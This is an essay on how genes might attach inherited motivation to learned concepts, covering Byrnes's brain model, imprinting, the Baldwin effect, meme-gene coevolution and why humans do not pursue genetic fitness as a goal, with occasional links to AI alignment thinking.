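In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, describes how inborn detectors and internal signals might fit together. He estimates that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume "learns from scratch", meaning its outputs are useless early in life and improve only through experience. He calls this part, which includes the cortex, the learning subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem, which has inherited reactions and rewards and simple senses of its own.

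*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) uses spiders to explain the mechanism. A brainstem circuit responds to a rough pattern of shape and movement, so it will also respond to some centipedes and may miss a spider that keeps still. When it responds, the steering subsystem produces a jolt of arousal.

Genes also supply what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. This receives signals from many parts of the learning subsystem and estimates how strongly the steering subsystem is about to react. It then compares its estimate with what happens:

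error = actual reaction − predicted reaction

Connections from whatever the person was thinking about strengthen if the reaction was stronger than predicted and weaken if it was weaker. The predictor thus learns to respond to the concept of a spider, the word "spider" and a certain corner of the basement, which all tend to precede the jolt. Its output can then set off the jolt by itself, so a person shudders on hearing that there is a spider behind them.

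This answers much of Turner's argument. Genes do not need to encode where the concept of a spider will form, because the predictor has many inputs and learning selects the useful ones. The adult ends up with a circuit that responds to thoughts about spiders, which Turner said genes could not hardcode. He is still right that genes did not specify the crucial connection.

The predictor might easily learn the wrong thing. If a man is daydreaming about a pop star when a spider appears, the simple rule would make him nervous about the pop star. Byrnes suggests that the steering subsystem prevents this by drawing attention to whatever set off the detector, so that the man stops daydreaming and is thinking about the spider when the predictor learns. The steering subsystem may also reduce the predictor's learning rate to almost zero during imagination and recall, so that these do not overwrite what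 it learned from sight.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) explains why reward based only on sensory signals would not be enough. If only the sight of a spider were unpleasant, a person could close their eyes and feel better, and would soon learn that an unseen spider is harmless. Singh and colleagues separated inherited reward from learned predictions of reward, and in their scheme a learned prediction of punishment would fade when no punishment followed. In Byrnes's scheme, the predictor comes before the reward, so the belief that a spider is nearby produces real punishment, and the person keeps avoiding spiders that they cannot see.

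He proposes a more elaborate version for caring about other people. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and movement signal that a person is thinking about someone else, and for a fraction of a second this shuts out awareness of the person's own body, so any feeling represented at that moment is likely to be the other person's. A predictor that has learned to recognise distress from the person's own experience now responds to the distress they attribute to someone else. The result is unpleasant if the steering subsystem has marked the other person as a friend and pleasant if it has marked them as an enemy.

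The mechanism would have errors of its own. People may feel nothing for someone they do not see as a person, and may feel sorry for a teddy bear. Because a friend's suffering is unpleasant, sympathy can also lead people to look away instead of helping.

Byrnes is confident about the inborn detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified. The most recent version, the preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the account as a sketch.

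### What the neuroscience supports

If genes specify many separate drives but leave most knowledge to learning, the parts of the brain that hold the drives should have a greater variety of cell types than the parts that learn. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, argue that recent cell atlases of the mouse brain show this pattern. The cortex and cerebellum contain most of the neurons but repeat a fairly small number of cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain far more types for their size. As the cortex and cerebellum grow, they mostly add more cells of the same types, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem add new types.

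The atlases fit Byrnes's division well but did not test it. Chen and Macosko use the same division to explain the pattern, in a review article that has not been peer reviewed. Some of the variety in cell types must also have little to do with goals. Swallowing, one of their examples, requires a circuit that coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing, and an animal could need many special cell types for jobs like this without having many inherited rewards. More direct evidence comes from the rodent experiments they cite, in which stimulating particular groups of cells produced thirst, itch, nausea or a state resembling social isolation.

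Songbirds are the clearest case of an inherited reward that depends on something learned. A young bird memorises an older tutor's song, then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, a magazine article about Byrnes's work, the bird's dopamine neurons respond to whether a note comes closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, these error signals are suppressed and the song stops changing. Genes cannot have specified the tutor's song, but the bird's reward system still rewards matching it. This is good evidence that inherited motivation can attach to learned content, although it does not show that the bird's brain uses Byrnes's predictors for this.

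Asterisk also describes a computer model, published by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in 2012, that learned one concept with the help of another. The model began with an inborn cue for one object setting another in motion. This cue picked out hands, since it is mostly hands that move things in an infant's surroundings. The model also had an inborn face detector, and it could learn the direction of a person's gaze by assuming that people tend to look at what their hands are doing. It learned only to recognise gaze, not to want anything, but it makes Cannell's longer chains more believable because two simple cues led it to a concept that neither of them described.

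Researchers have good evidence for inborn detectors, for learning driven by several kinds of dopamine signal, and for hypothalamic circuits that affect social behaviour. It is much less clear that these mechanisms combine in humans to attach shame or sympathy to particular learned concepts. Asterisk is sympathetic to Byrnes but calls his theory "far from validated in its details", and expects that a proper test would need very large brain-mapping projects.

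One of Turner's readers suggested looking for another kind of evidence, a gene whose only noticeable effect is to change how people think about seeking power. Such a gene would show, without anyone having to trace the wiring, that genes can influence a single abstract concern, however indirectly. Pope replied that he and Turner cared about the mechanism because they hoped to copy it in AI. But the indirect influence is what matters for the Baldwin effect, because selection can act on any inherited difference in what animals come to value.

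### From a learned attachment to an inherited one

The theories so far describe how an inherited pointer might work, but not how it evolved. The Baldwin effect is one possible explanation. Some animals learn to value a useful thing with no special help from their genes. They differ in what catches their attention, how strongly certain sights affect them and how rewarding they find certain experiences, and some of these differences are heritable. If valuing the thing sooner or more reliably improves survival, the genetic variants that lead animals to do so will spread.

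A chick's attachment to its mother is a useful example because the resulting behavior is well known. According to Chamberlain's review of imprinting, Thomas More described the phenomenon in *Utopia* in 1516, and the ethologist Douglas Spalding reported in 1873 that young chicks follow the first moving object they meet. Spalding thought this was an innate instinct, and chicks do follow without training, but each chick still has to learn whom to follow.

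Suppose the distant ancestors of these birds had no tendency to follow anything, but did inherit a liking for warmth and food. A chick that stayed near the hen got more of both, and after enough experience it would come to value the hen herself. This step is conjecture, since no one can observe those ancestors, but there is some evidence that it could have happened. *Imprinting in Autonomous Artificial Agents Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes simulated agents that had a general learning method and a reward for curiosity, but no instinct to follow a parent. Agents raised together developed behaviour like imprinting. A general learner can therefore acquire this kind of attachment, at least in a simple world.

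The next step requires chicks to differ genetically in how readily the attachment forms. One might be more attracted to movement, while another finds being close to a large object more comforting. The most relevant evidence concerns mate choice in mice. Harvard Magazine's *Sexual imprinting and speciation in deer mice* (2018) reports an experiment in which pups of two related species grew up with foster parents of the other species. As adults, the mice could choose between potential mates of the two species. Which species they preferred depended largely on who had raised them, but this effect was stronger in one species than in the other. This suggests that the strength of a pointer can evolve, but it does not show how much chicks of one species differ in attachment to their mothers.

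Selection would then favour chicks that became attached sooner. If an unattached chick has a 2 per cent chance of getting lost and dying in any hour, a chick that takes 20 hours to learn has a 67 per cent chance of surviving this period, and one that takes 10 hours has an 82 per cent chance. A gene that halves the learning time from 20 hours to 10 raises survival by about 22 per cent, but halving it from two hours to one raises survival by only 2 per cent. As in Hinton and Nowlan's model, selection is strong at first and then weakens, so it may leave a short period of learning in place.

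These numbers are invented, and nobody has bred chicks to see whether this happens. But the fly experiments show that selection can change what animals learn about most easily. Dunlap and Stephens's flies evolved to learn best from whichever cue, colour or smell, had reliably accompanied quinine in earlier generations. A similar change in chicks, towards learning about large moving things, would be the beginning of a pointer.

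A pointer also seems easier to evolve in small steps than the wiring that Turner ruled out. Under Mayley's condition, small genetic changes must be able to supply part of a trait. A slightly stronger interest in movement could shorten learning slightly, and a further increase could shorten it more, whereas a connection to the exact location of a learned concept is useless if it ends in the wrong place.

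Genes should take over only the parts of the task that stay the same. In nearly every generation, a chick's mother is large, close and moving, so an inherited detector for these features will usually be right. Her markings and voice differ from one brood to the next, so a detector for one hen's markings would fail most chicks. The comparison between inherited preferences and learning in egg-laying flies applies here to two parts of a single attachment. *Imprint Enabled Evolution*, a preprint on the evolution of imprinting, argues that such learning also gives natural selection a wider range of body forms to work on. This could be because chicks learn whatever plumage their mother has, so a hen with unusual plumage does not lose them.

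The order of events is the weakest part of this account. Watkins's objection to the Baldwin effect applies here too, since a mutation that made chicks follow moving objects might have been useful even if no chick had ever learned to value a hen. Part of the reply to him still holds, because a chick that followed every moving object all its life would eventually follow a fox. The crude detector is therefore useful only to an animal that can learn which moving objects to follow. This shows that the ability to learn had to come first, but not that earlier chicks had already learned to value hens, which a Baldwin effect requires.

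An experiment could test whether a learned interest can come first and an inborn one evolve from it. Researchers could start with animals that have no inborn interest in an object but learn to value it because it brings food. They would breed from the animals that learned soonest and check whether later generations approached the object, or became attached to it, before it had brought them anything. They would also need a comparison line that never had the chance to learn. If only the learning line changed, the learned interest would have led to the inborn one.

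The same route might explain why people value some things for their own sake that a perfect reasoner would pursue only as a means. Byrnes gives curiosity, play and avoiding injury as examples. Singh and colleagues' simulations suggested that animals with short lives and limited reasoning may do better if they enjoy such things. In a discussion of Byrnes's essay on the wish for approval, *Social drives 2*, a reader objected that this wish could sustain the enforcement of social norms but could not have started it. The reply proposed two stages, in which social dynamics first arise from non-social causes and then have effects of their own. This resembles a Baldwin effect, but it is a suggestion without evidence that the wish arose this way.

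### What a pointer encodes

A chick's genes encode a detector for a few typical features of a mother, a tendency to approach whatever sets it off, and an early period when attachment forms easily. The chick must learn what its own mother looks like, how to tell her from other hens, and how to reach her when something is in the way. A songbird's genes encode a tendency to memorise a tutor's song and a reward for matching the memory. The song itself comes from the tutor, so the songbird, like the chick, does not inherit a description of the thing it ends up wanting.

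This makes a pointer more flexible than an inherited behaviour but less reliable than an inherited taste. A bird that inherited one fixed song could not learn the song of a new neighbourhood. A liking for sweetness doesn't have to be learned, whereas a chick without a mother may attach itself permanently to the wrong thing. Such an error is harder to correct once learning has replaced the inborn detector, because the animal now wants the particular thing it learned.

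*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, an online essay, suggests that pointers can have quite abstract targets. It notes that people plan for decades to gain prestige, although the signs of prestige vary greatly between cultures. People seek it even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces, so they cannot simply be pursuing admiring looks. The essay contrasts this with men's sexual preferences, which seem to stay tied to visible features even when a man knows that a woman is infertile.

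Several readers of the essay doubted that status is a single target. People have many motives related to status, and observers may have defined the word to fit whatever people turned out to seek. One reader distinguished four claims: that people are motivated by a learned concept, that they make long plans to achieve it, that they have one unified goal, and that this goal matches an independent definition. For status, the evidence is good for the first two claims and poor for the last two.

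Byrnes thinks the wish for approval begins with face-to-face encounters in which someone feels pleased while thinking about us. Learned predictors then extend it to similar situations, including those online. This works because we apply the same concept of happiness to ourselves and to others, so a predictor trained on our own feelings also responds to theirs. Most abstract concepts, including genetic fitness, have no such overlap with anything an inborn circuit can detect. Genes can attach motivation to a concept far removed from the senses, but only if ordinary life provides a series of similar experiences that link the inborn cue to that concept.

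## From a cultural package to an inherited inclination

People learn many of their values as part of a larger package. Children raised in a religion learn whom to admire along with its stories, rituals and rules. An apprentice potter picks up a sense of what makes a pot good while learning techniques. In 1976 the biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" for information that people copy from each other by imitation. A memeplex is a set of memes that people pass on together. If a memeplex lasts for many generations, and the people who acquire it raise more children as a result, selection could favour genes that help people acquire it. Some of those genes might work by making parts of the package attractive from the start.

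### Genes that are useful only in company

As Papineau argued for the woodpecker finches, a gene that helps with part of a complicated practice may have no value until there are others to copy. He gives another example in herring gulls, which open shellfish by dropping them from the air onto something hard. He supposes that young gulls learn this from older ones. A gull born with a tendency to pick up clams then has less to learn, but the tendency would be useless among gulls that had never dropped a clam.

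This is a better answer to Watkins than the squirrel example, because the gene's value depends on a habit that other gulls have already learned. That dependence ends only when genes supply every component but one, because a gene for the last component then helps a gull even if no other gull drops clams.

Somebody still has to invent the practice, but with social learning one discovery can be enough for everyone. If each individual has a chance *k* of discovering it alone, the chance that at least one of *n* individuals does so is 1 − (1 − *k*)ⁿ. If each has a 10 per cent chance, a group of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of at least one discovery. If each has only a one in a thousand chance, a population of 1,000 still has a 63 per cent chance.

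The practice must then spread, and Papineau points out in *The Cultural Origins of Cognitive Adaptations* that many kinds of social learning spread complicated skills poorly. A bird that follows others to a feeding site still has to work out how to feed there. An animal that copies movements without understanding their purpose may copy useless ones. People can see what a technique achieves and copy it for that reason, so Papineau thinks learned practices had far more opportunity to come under genetic control in our recent ancestors than in other animals.

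People can also see that smoking brings pleasure or status, and take it up themselves. Selection will not favour genes that help people take up a habit that lowers their fitness. Whether harmful habits spread depends on who learns from whom. A habit that children learn only from their parents spreads if the families that have it leave more descendants, so harmful habits passed on this way tend to die out. Selection may also favour parents who teach, since their own children benefit. A habit that passes between friends can spread even if it harms them all. Papineau cites studies suggesting that parents are important teachers in traditional societies, but few practices can pass only from parent to child. A religion, for example, can grow by winning converts even if its members have fewer children than their neighbours.

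A practice can also become more valuable as more individuals adopt it. Papineau, developing an idea of Godfrey-Smith's, gives the example of nut-eating animals in a year when there are only enough nuts for 90 per cent of them. When few can climb trees, an animal that waits for nuts to fall will probably still eat. Once most have learned to climb, one that cannot will starve, so a gene that makes climbing easier to learn becomes much more useful. Something similar could happen in a village where everyone shares a religion, if people who cannot take part have trouble finding spouses or trading partners.

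### What such a gene is worth

A simple formula brings these conditions together. The selective advantage of a gene that helps people acquire a practice is roughly

*s* = *q* · *b* · (*l*₁ − *l*₀) − *c*

Here *q* is the share of people who already have the practice, and so the chance that a young person has someone to learn from. The practice adds *b* to the fitness of anyone who acquires it. When they have someone to learn from, people with the gene acquire the practice with probability *l*₁ and people without the gene with probability *l*₀. The gene lowers its carriers' fitness by *c*, perhaps by drawing their attention away from other things, whether or not anyone around them has the practice.

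To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 80 per cent of people have the practice, that it raises fitness by 5 per cent, and that the gene raises the chance of acquiring it from 0.6 to 0.8 but itself lowers fitness by 0.2 per cent. Then the gene's advantage is *s* = 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.2 − 0.002 = 0.006, or 0.6 per cent per generation.

A population of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of each gene, so a new variant starts as one copy in 20,000. If the variant has an advantage *s* of 0.6 per cent, its ratio to the old one grows by a factor of about *e*ˢ in each generation. Spreading from a single copy to nearly all of them takes about 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the number of people. Here that is about 3,300 generations, or roughly 83,000 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Only about 1 in 80 new mutations with this advantage survives the first generations, when chance can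 easily eliminate it.

| Change to the example | *s* | What happens to the gene |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006 | Spreads in about 3,300 generations |
| Benefit of the practice rises to 0.10 | 0.014 | Spreads in about 1,400 generations |
| Only 20% of people have the practice | 0 | Drifts |
| Benefit of the practice falls to 0.01 | −0.0004 | Tends to disappear |
| Teaching raises *l*₀ to 0.78 | −0.0012 | Tends to disappear |

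In this example, the gene has no advantage until the practice has spread by learning alone to more than a fifth of the population. Morgan and colleagues credit a similar point to Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009), who argued that a learned trait may have to be widespread before selection for genes that support it can overcome drift.

The last row shows that a culture can remove the selection it created. When teaching improves, 78 per cent of people who have a teacher but lack the gene acquire the practice. The gene raises that figure by only two percentage points, too little to offset the harm it does to fitness.

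### Can memes drive genes?

The psychologist Susan Blackmore makes a bolder claim, which she calls memetic driving. In her account, people who are best at copying popular memes gain status, survive better and attract more mates, so genes for copying those memes spread. Better copying allows more memes to spread, and the cycle repeats. Blackmore uses this to explain the growth of the human brain, the origin of language and the enjoyment of music. She argues that once early humans imitated sounds, those who could copy the most successful tunes had an advantage, and musical ability increased. Her music example comes closest to an inherited goal, because someone who enjoys music from an early age already has a standard for ranking sounds.

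She also expects memes to change faster and faster until genes cannot keep up, after which memes that harm their carriers' fitness can spread. In *On Meme-Gene Coevolution*, Bull, Holland and Blackmore (2000) tested this part of the theory with an abstract model that the biologist Stuart Kauffman had designed for species that evolve together.

The model has 64 genes and 64 memes, each with two possible states. A gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own state, the states of *K* other genes, and the states of *C* memes. A meme's contribution depends in the same way on *K* other memes and *C* genes. The program assigns a random number between 0 and 1 to every combination of these states. If *K* and *C* are both 1, for example, each gene has a table of 2³ = 8 numbers. The fitness of the genes is the average of their 64 contributions, and the fitness of the memes is the average of theirs.

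At each step, the program flips one gene at random and keeps the change if it raises the genes' average with the memes held fixed. It changes the memes by the same rule, but more or less often than the genes. Bull and his co-authors ran the model for 5,000 steps of gene evolution and averaged the results of 100 runs for each setting.

When each gene depended on more than about two memes, the speed of the memes had a large effect. The genes began to do worse when the memes took one step for every thirty gene steps. When the memes took ten steps for every gene step, the genes effectively stopped improving. Where genes and memes depended on each other most, the genes' average fitness was about 0.5, the same as for random settings. Each change in the memes alters which genes work best, so slow genes keep adapting to memes that have since changed. The memes did better the faster they changed,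 until they were about thirty times as fast as the genes.

In a second version, the program blocked a percentage of the meme changes that would have lowered the genes' fitness. When memes changed quickly, the genes benefited reliably only if the program blocked more than about 70 per cent of these changes. Bull and colleagues suggest that large brains may have evolved partly to reject harmful memes. This goes beyond their model, because they chose the percentage themselves and did not simulate the evolution of brains.

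The simulation supports the idea that fast-changing memes can harm genes, but it doesn't show memetic driving. Its genes cannot evolve a better ability to copy memes. The model also has no learning during life, so it leaves out the Baldwin effect, as Bull and colleagues acknowledge. Its results even pose a problem for the theory, since genes that cannot keep up with memes cannot evolve to copy particular ones. Memetic driving would work better if the memes kept changing while the abilities people needed to copy them stayed the same. Blackmore's examples fit this condition fairly well. A good ear, for instance, helps people copy tunes even if new ones replace the old in every generation.

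Bull and colleagues also describe a simulation by Michael Best that comes closer to a cultural Baldwin effect. Agents that learned by imitation guided genetic evolution towards a useful goal, as individual learners do in other models. When Best made culture and genes favour opposite goals, genetic evolution combined with individual learning outweighed culture.

### Culture that moves too fast or teaches too well

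Language provides the best-developed example of culture changing faster than genes. Chater, Reali and Christiansen (2009; described by Heyes and colleagues) simulated a population whose members had to learn a language whose features each had two possible values. A gene could incline its carrier towards one value of a feature, or it could be neutral, which let the carrier learn either value, but more slowly. Fitness depended only on learning speed.

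When the language stayed the same for 500 generations, the neutral genes disappeared and the population evolved an inherited bias towards each correct value. This is the expected Baldwin effect. When the language changed as fast as the genes or faster, the neutral genes came to predominate, because a bias towards the language of one's ancestors had become a handicap.

Real languages change much faster than genes. The Indo-European languages, which include Hindi, Danish and Welsh, have diverged within about 10,000 years, or 400 generations. In that time, the new variant in the illustration would rise only from one copy in 20,000 to about one in 1,800. A variant that already made up 10 per cent of the copies would reach about 55 per cent, so selection could make an existing variant common, but only if it favoured the same feature throughout those 400 generations. A variant that helped with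 only one version of a practice would be harmful on average unless that version was current in more than a quarter of generations.

Heyes and colleagues reject the reply that genes need to encode only the features that all languages share, since those do not change. They call it circular, because the Baldwin effect was supposed to explain how such features became universal. They also argue that if genes had adapted to grammar, separate populations should have adapted to different grammars. The ancestors of Warlpiri speakers in Australia separated from those of Indo-European speakers at least 40,000 years ago, yet Warlpiri speakers have no special difficulty learning English.

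Inherited biases may stay weak even when a culture changes slowly. In the argument associated with Thompson, Kirby and Smith (2016), learners' slight preferences accumulate as a language passes between generations, until the language suits the learners. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that speakers can form questions in two ways, A and B. If 99.9 per cent of children who hear A learn A, 98 per cent of children who hear B learn B, and the rest switch to the other form, then after many generations about 95 per cent of speakers will use A, although the two forms are almost equally easy to learn.

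A child with this slight bias will match its teacher 99.8 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for a child whose genes allowed only A. Culture has already turned a weak preference into a strong regularity, so a stronger preference has no advantage. This reasoning applies best to conventions, where the aim is to do what others do. It is weaker for techniques where one method is better, since a child who is sure to learn the better way of sharpening a blade benefits even if the teacher uses the worse one.

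Morgan and colleagues also looked at how good teaching affects selection. In the cultural version of their simulation, an organism that lacks the fixed allele for a trait learns the trait with probability

*p* = *p*ₘᵢₙ + (*p*ₘₐₓ − *p*ₘᵢₙ)*ρ*

where *ρ* is the share of the previous generation that had the trait. The chance of learning therefore rises from *p*ₘᵢₙ when nobody has the trait to *p*ₘₐₓ when everybody does. When *p*ₘₐₓ was 1, only about 10 per cent of alleles were fixed ones in the end, the same as mutation alone would maintain. When it was 0, the figure was about 90 per cent. The chance of learning without models, *p*ₘᵢₙ, had about a sixth as much influence, because by the later generations most organisms had models to learn from.

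In another version, learning rarely worked until 75 per cent of the previous generation had the trait, and then nearly always worked. Fixed alleles spread at first because organisms without them usually failed to learn. This made the trait common enough for learning to become reliable. Selection for the fixed alleles then weakened, they became rare again, and the population ended up relying on culture. The researchers suggest that genes may now provide little support for language acquisition, even if they once provided more.

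This is compatible with Papineau's claim that the spread of a practice creates selection for genes, because the genes in the two cases do different things. A fixed allele in the simulation supplies its trait without any learning, so it is most useful when there is nobody to learn from, whereas a gull's tendency to pick up clams is useful only when there are other gulls to learn from. A gene that helps with learning can still lose its value as the practice spreads, because having more teachers may also make learning easier for those without the gene. In the earlier illustration, suppose that people without the gene have a 30 per cent chance of learning when half the population has the practice, and a 78 per cent chance when everyone has it. The gene's advantage would then fall from about 0.01 to −0.001. Selection for the gene would be strongest while the practice was common enough to copy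 but still hard to learn.

### What seems to have become innate

If culture usually changes too fast or is taught too well for genes to encode its details, genes should have adapted mainly to what different cultures have in common. Heyes and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from psychological experiments. They argue that the Baldwin effect has changed peripheral processes, which include perception, movement, attention and motivation, but has had little effect on central ones, meaning the memory and inference that link what an animal perceives to what it does.

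Part of their evidence comes from rats. In 1966 the psychologist John Garcia and his colleagues reported that rats readily associated a flavour with illness, and lights and sounds with an electric shock, but not a flavour with a shock, or lights and sounds with illness. Many psychologists concluded that rats had a specialised mechanism for learning about poisons. Later experiments showed that rats do learn to avoid a flavour that precedes a shock if the delay between them is longer. Rats also learn to associate lights and sounds with illness, which becomes clear when researchers measure whether they freeze or avoid a place, as well as how much they drink.

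Researchers gave rats a pleasant flavour followed by an injection that caused either nausea or pain. The rats stopped drinking equally quickly in both cases, but their reactions to the flavour differed. It made them pull disgusted faces if it had preceded nausea, and freeze if it had preceded pain. Cues other than flavours had the same two effects. The rats seem to have one way of learning what predicts harm, and separate inherited reactions to different kinds of harm.

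Experiments on people suggest a similar explanation for the fear of snakes. Researchers have rarely found that people learn to fear snakes faster than flowers, and most of the studies in which the fear of snakes faded more slowly came from a single laboratory. To separate learning from attention, the psychologist Peter Lovibond and his colleagues taught people that one picture in each pair predicted a shock, then showed them both pictures at once. Some pairs included something like a snake, and others contained only harmless things such as a mountain and a flower. Pairs with a snake alarmed people more, whether or not the snake was the picture that predicted the shock. If people learned more strongly about snakes, this should have happened only when the snake predicted the shock. Snakes therefore seem to draw attention regardless of what people have learned about them. Infants of six to nine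 months also attend more closely to snakes than to elephants, but their hearts slow down, which is a sign of interest rather than fear.

Heyes and colleagues apply the same division to language and imitation. Speaking requires a kind of rapid control over the tongue, lips, larynx and breathing that no other primate has. These demands are much the same in every language and have lasted a long time, so genes could adapt to them. Populations that speak tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, differ from others in how common certain gene variants are. One of those genes is associated with how well individuals hear tones. These correlations cannot show whether the genes influenced the languages or the languages influenced the genes.

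A study in Brisbane tested more than 100 babies four times in their first nine weeks and found no evidence that they imitated any of nine actions. For example, they were no more likely to stick out their tongues after seeing someone do so than after seeing a different action. Psychologists once thought that newborns could imitate faces, which would suggest an innate ability. Adults also learn very quickly to respond to an opening hand by closing their own, which would be surprising if genes had linked seeing an action to performing the same one. But a child would have more to copy because people seek company more than chimpanzees do and, from infancy, pay special attention to faces and moving hands.

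The article offers two possible reasons for this pattern. Central processes may be so closely connected that changing one would disrupt many others, much as changing an animal's circulation is riskier than changing its teeth. Alternatively, culture may already pass on central skills so reliably that genes would add nothing, as in the simulations of cultural inheritance.

This is fairly good evidence about where inherited specialisation lies, but much poorer evidence that it arose through the Baldwin effect. An inborn attention to snakes could have spread by mutation and selection even if our ancestors had never learned to avoid them. Heyes and colleagues ask how confidently anyone can distinguish the two histories. They also accept that the rat experiments undermine the older evidence for a change in central processes without proving that those processes have stayed the same. The word "peripheral"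 can also mislead by making the changes sound minor. A pointer consists largely of attention and motivation, so peripheral changes could be enough for an inherited goal.

Others expect genes to contribute more. Papineau thinks general learning can't fully explain how easily children learn language and come to understand other minds from so little evidence. Morgan and colleagues expect genes to support control of the tongue and also some linguistic concepts, such as the use of symbols. They regard children's rapid learning as consistent with a past Baldwin effect. But rapid learning does not prove there was one, because a language that has evolved to suit its learners will also be easy to learn.

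Cecilia Heyes (2018) had already defended the broader theory that imitation, mind reading and language are "cognitive gadgets", ways of thinking that cultural evolution has shaped and that children acquire from other people. The journal published this account with commentaries, including one by the psychologist Marco Del Giudice that called it "a provocative but flawed manifesto" in its title. Other researchers have proposed that part of imitation itself became genetically inherited, either the ability to break an observed action into a sequence or the link between seeing an action and doing it. The 2020 article replies that people use the same mechanisms to follow sequences of body movements and of lifeless objects, and that they readily learn to link seeing one action with doing a different one. It is more favourable to the suggestion that people evolved to find imitation rewarding, although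 a general liking for company would explain the same behaviour.

### Religion and craft

The parts of a religion that vary between neighbouring peoples could hardly have become innate. The names of gods, the dates of festivals and the lists of forbidden foods change too quickly, and children who hear them every week learn them without special help. Singing and moving together, watching respected elders, and feeling uncomfortable when others disapprove are better candidates. They accompany very different doctrines, and a child can sense them directly, so genes could tie reward or attention to them. But all of them occur outside religion too, so an inherited inclination toward them need not have evolved because of religion.

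Religious rules are a harder case, and the evidence is disputed. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people inherit a specialised mechanism that picks up whatever rules their community has and makes them want to follow those rules for their own sake and punish anyone who breaks them. The motivation would be innate and the rules learned, so the mechanism would be a pointer to the rules of a memeplex. As evidence, researchers cite three-year-olds who protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and adults who pay to punish cheats in anonymous games.

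Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues instead that people obey and enforce rules partly through inherited processes that serve many other purposes in many species. She attributes the rest to ways of reasoning about rules that children develop through contact with other people. The puppet experiments fit either theory, because a three-year-old has already had three years of praise and correction. Both theories leave the content of the rules to culture, but they disagree about whether any part of the motivation evolved specifically for rules.

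A craft divides in a similar way. People must remove the cyanide from cassava before eating it (Heyes, 2020), and the Yandruwandha people of Australia had to soak nardoo seeds to make them safe to eat. Genes for either procedure would be useless wherever the plant did not grow. But a child inclined to copy every step an adult took, including steps with no obvious purpose, would be safer with both plants. Children do copy more than they need to, and more than chimpanzees do. Steadier hands and an interest in watching other people's hands would also help with almost any craft.

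An inclination to copy could become too strong, however. Many tasks require partners to do opposite things, such as one pulling while the other pushes. Heyes and colleagues suggest that an inborn urge to match would make these tasks harder to learn. A general interest in other people carries less of this risk, though it would attract a child to whatever practices its community had. It could draw a child into a religion that encouraged large families or one that praised celibacy. Selection could still favour it if, over many generations, most of what children learned this way left them with more descendants.

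## Why evolution did not give us the goal of spreading our genes

Hunger, curiosity and an interest in other people spread because they tended to give our ancestors more descendants. We did not instead inherit the single goal of spreading our genes, though that might seem simpler. People with that goal would eat, explore and make friends only when doing so helped spread their genes. They would be pursuing inclusive genetic fitness, which is an individual's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and through its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. A woman's relatedness is one half to her child and one quarter to her nephew, so saving three nephews does more for her genes (three quarters) than raising one more child (one half).

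Hardly anyone makes decisions by calculating how best to spread their genes. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagines an offer to replace a person's enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that does the same useful work, such as finding safe places with plenty of food, but does it better and by calculation. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, as most people probably would. He also expects parents would still love their children even if the children somehow gave up their genomes.

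Inclusive fitness is an abstract calculative goal, meaning that it is stated as a general quantity and anyone pursuing it has to reason out what to do. Genes can come to support many things that animals first learn, but they never came to support this goal.

### What the Baldwin effect would need

An online essay about AI training, *Thoughts About how RLHF and Related “Prosaic” Approaches Could be Used*, led to a discussion in which its author set out what evolution would have needed. In slightly different words, the conditions are:

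1. Some people already want to spread their genes.
2. They make plans with this aim and carry them out.
3. The plans leave them with more descendants than their existing drives would.
4. Heritable differences between people can make the wish stronger.

If all four conditions held, the wish could become innate as the squirrels' nut-cracking did, starting with people who reached it by their own reasoning or learned it from their elders. If the plans worked but no genes affected the wish, it would remain a custom. If genes affected the wish but the plans failed, selection would weaken it.

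### A concept from 1964

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out in *Thou Art Godshatter* that nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century, so nobody could have wanted it. The biologist W. D. Hamilton published the theory of inclusive fitness in 1964, about two and a half generations ago, and even a very useful gene needs hundreds of generations to spread from a single copy.

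The concept is also easy to get wrong. Yudkowsky notes that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of our genes, yet a sister is still a closer relative. Relatedness concerns the gene variants that differ between members of the same species, and a sister has a one in two chance of sharing any one of these.

Taken strictly, the argument fails at the first condition. But people had rougher versions of the idea long before Hamilton. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell cites the biblical command to be fruitful and multiply, and noble families' concern with bloodlines and legacies. Someone who wants a large and lasting family doesn't need to know what a gene is, so the other conditions are worth testing on this older wish.

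### Why plans seldom beat appetites

Yudkowsky accepts that a creature with no goal except reproduction could exist. Even without hunger, it would eat because it would know that starving prevents reproduction, and it would investigate its surroundings for the same kind of reason. But it would need an enormous amount of knowledge about what leads to descendants, much of which biologists have worked out only in the last century. Yudkowsky writes that without this knowledge, a creature trying to maximise its fitness "would fall flat on its face".

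People could not easily have learned from experience which behaviours spread their genes. Generous people might have 4.2 surviving grandchildren on average and stingy people 4, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals vary) of 4 in each group. A statistician would then need records of about 6,300 people of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and no hunter-gatherer knew that many families. Yet an inherited inclination to generosity that raised fitness by 5 per cent could spread through a population of 10,000 in about 400 generations, even though nobody would notice that it helped.

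*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) uses an economic model to explain why people care about food for its own sake, when a rational creature could want only offspring and treat food as a means to that end. The explanation is that genes and individuals have different information. Genes reflect a long evolutionary history in which fatty food was good for survival, so it would be wasteful for each individual to discover this again, whereas only the individual can know where the prey is today.

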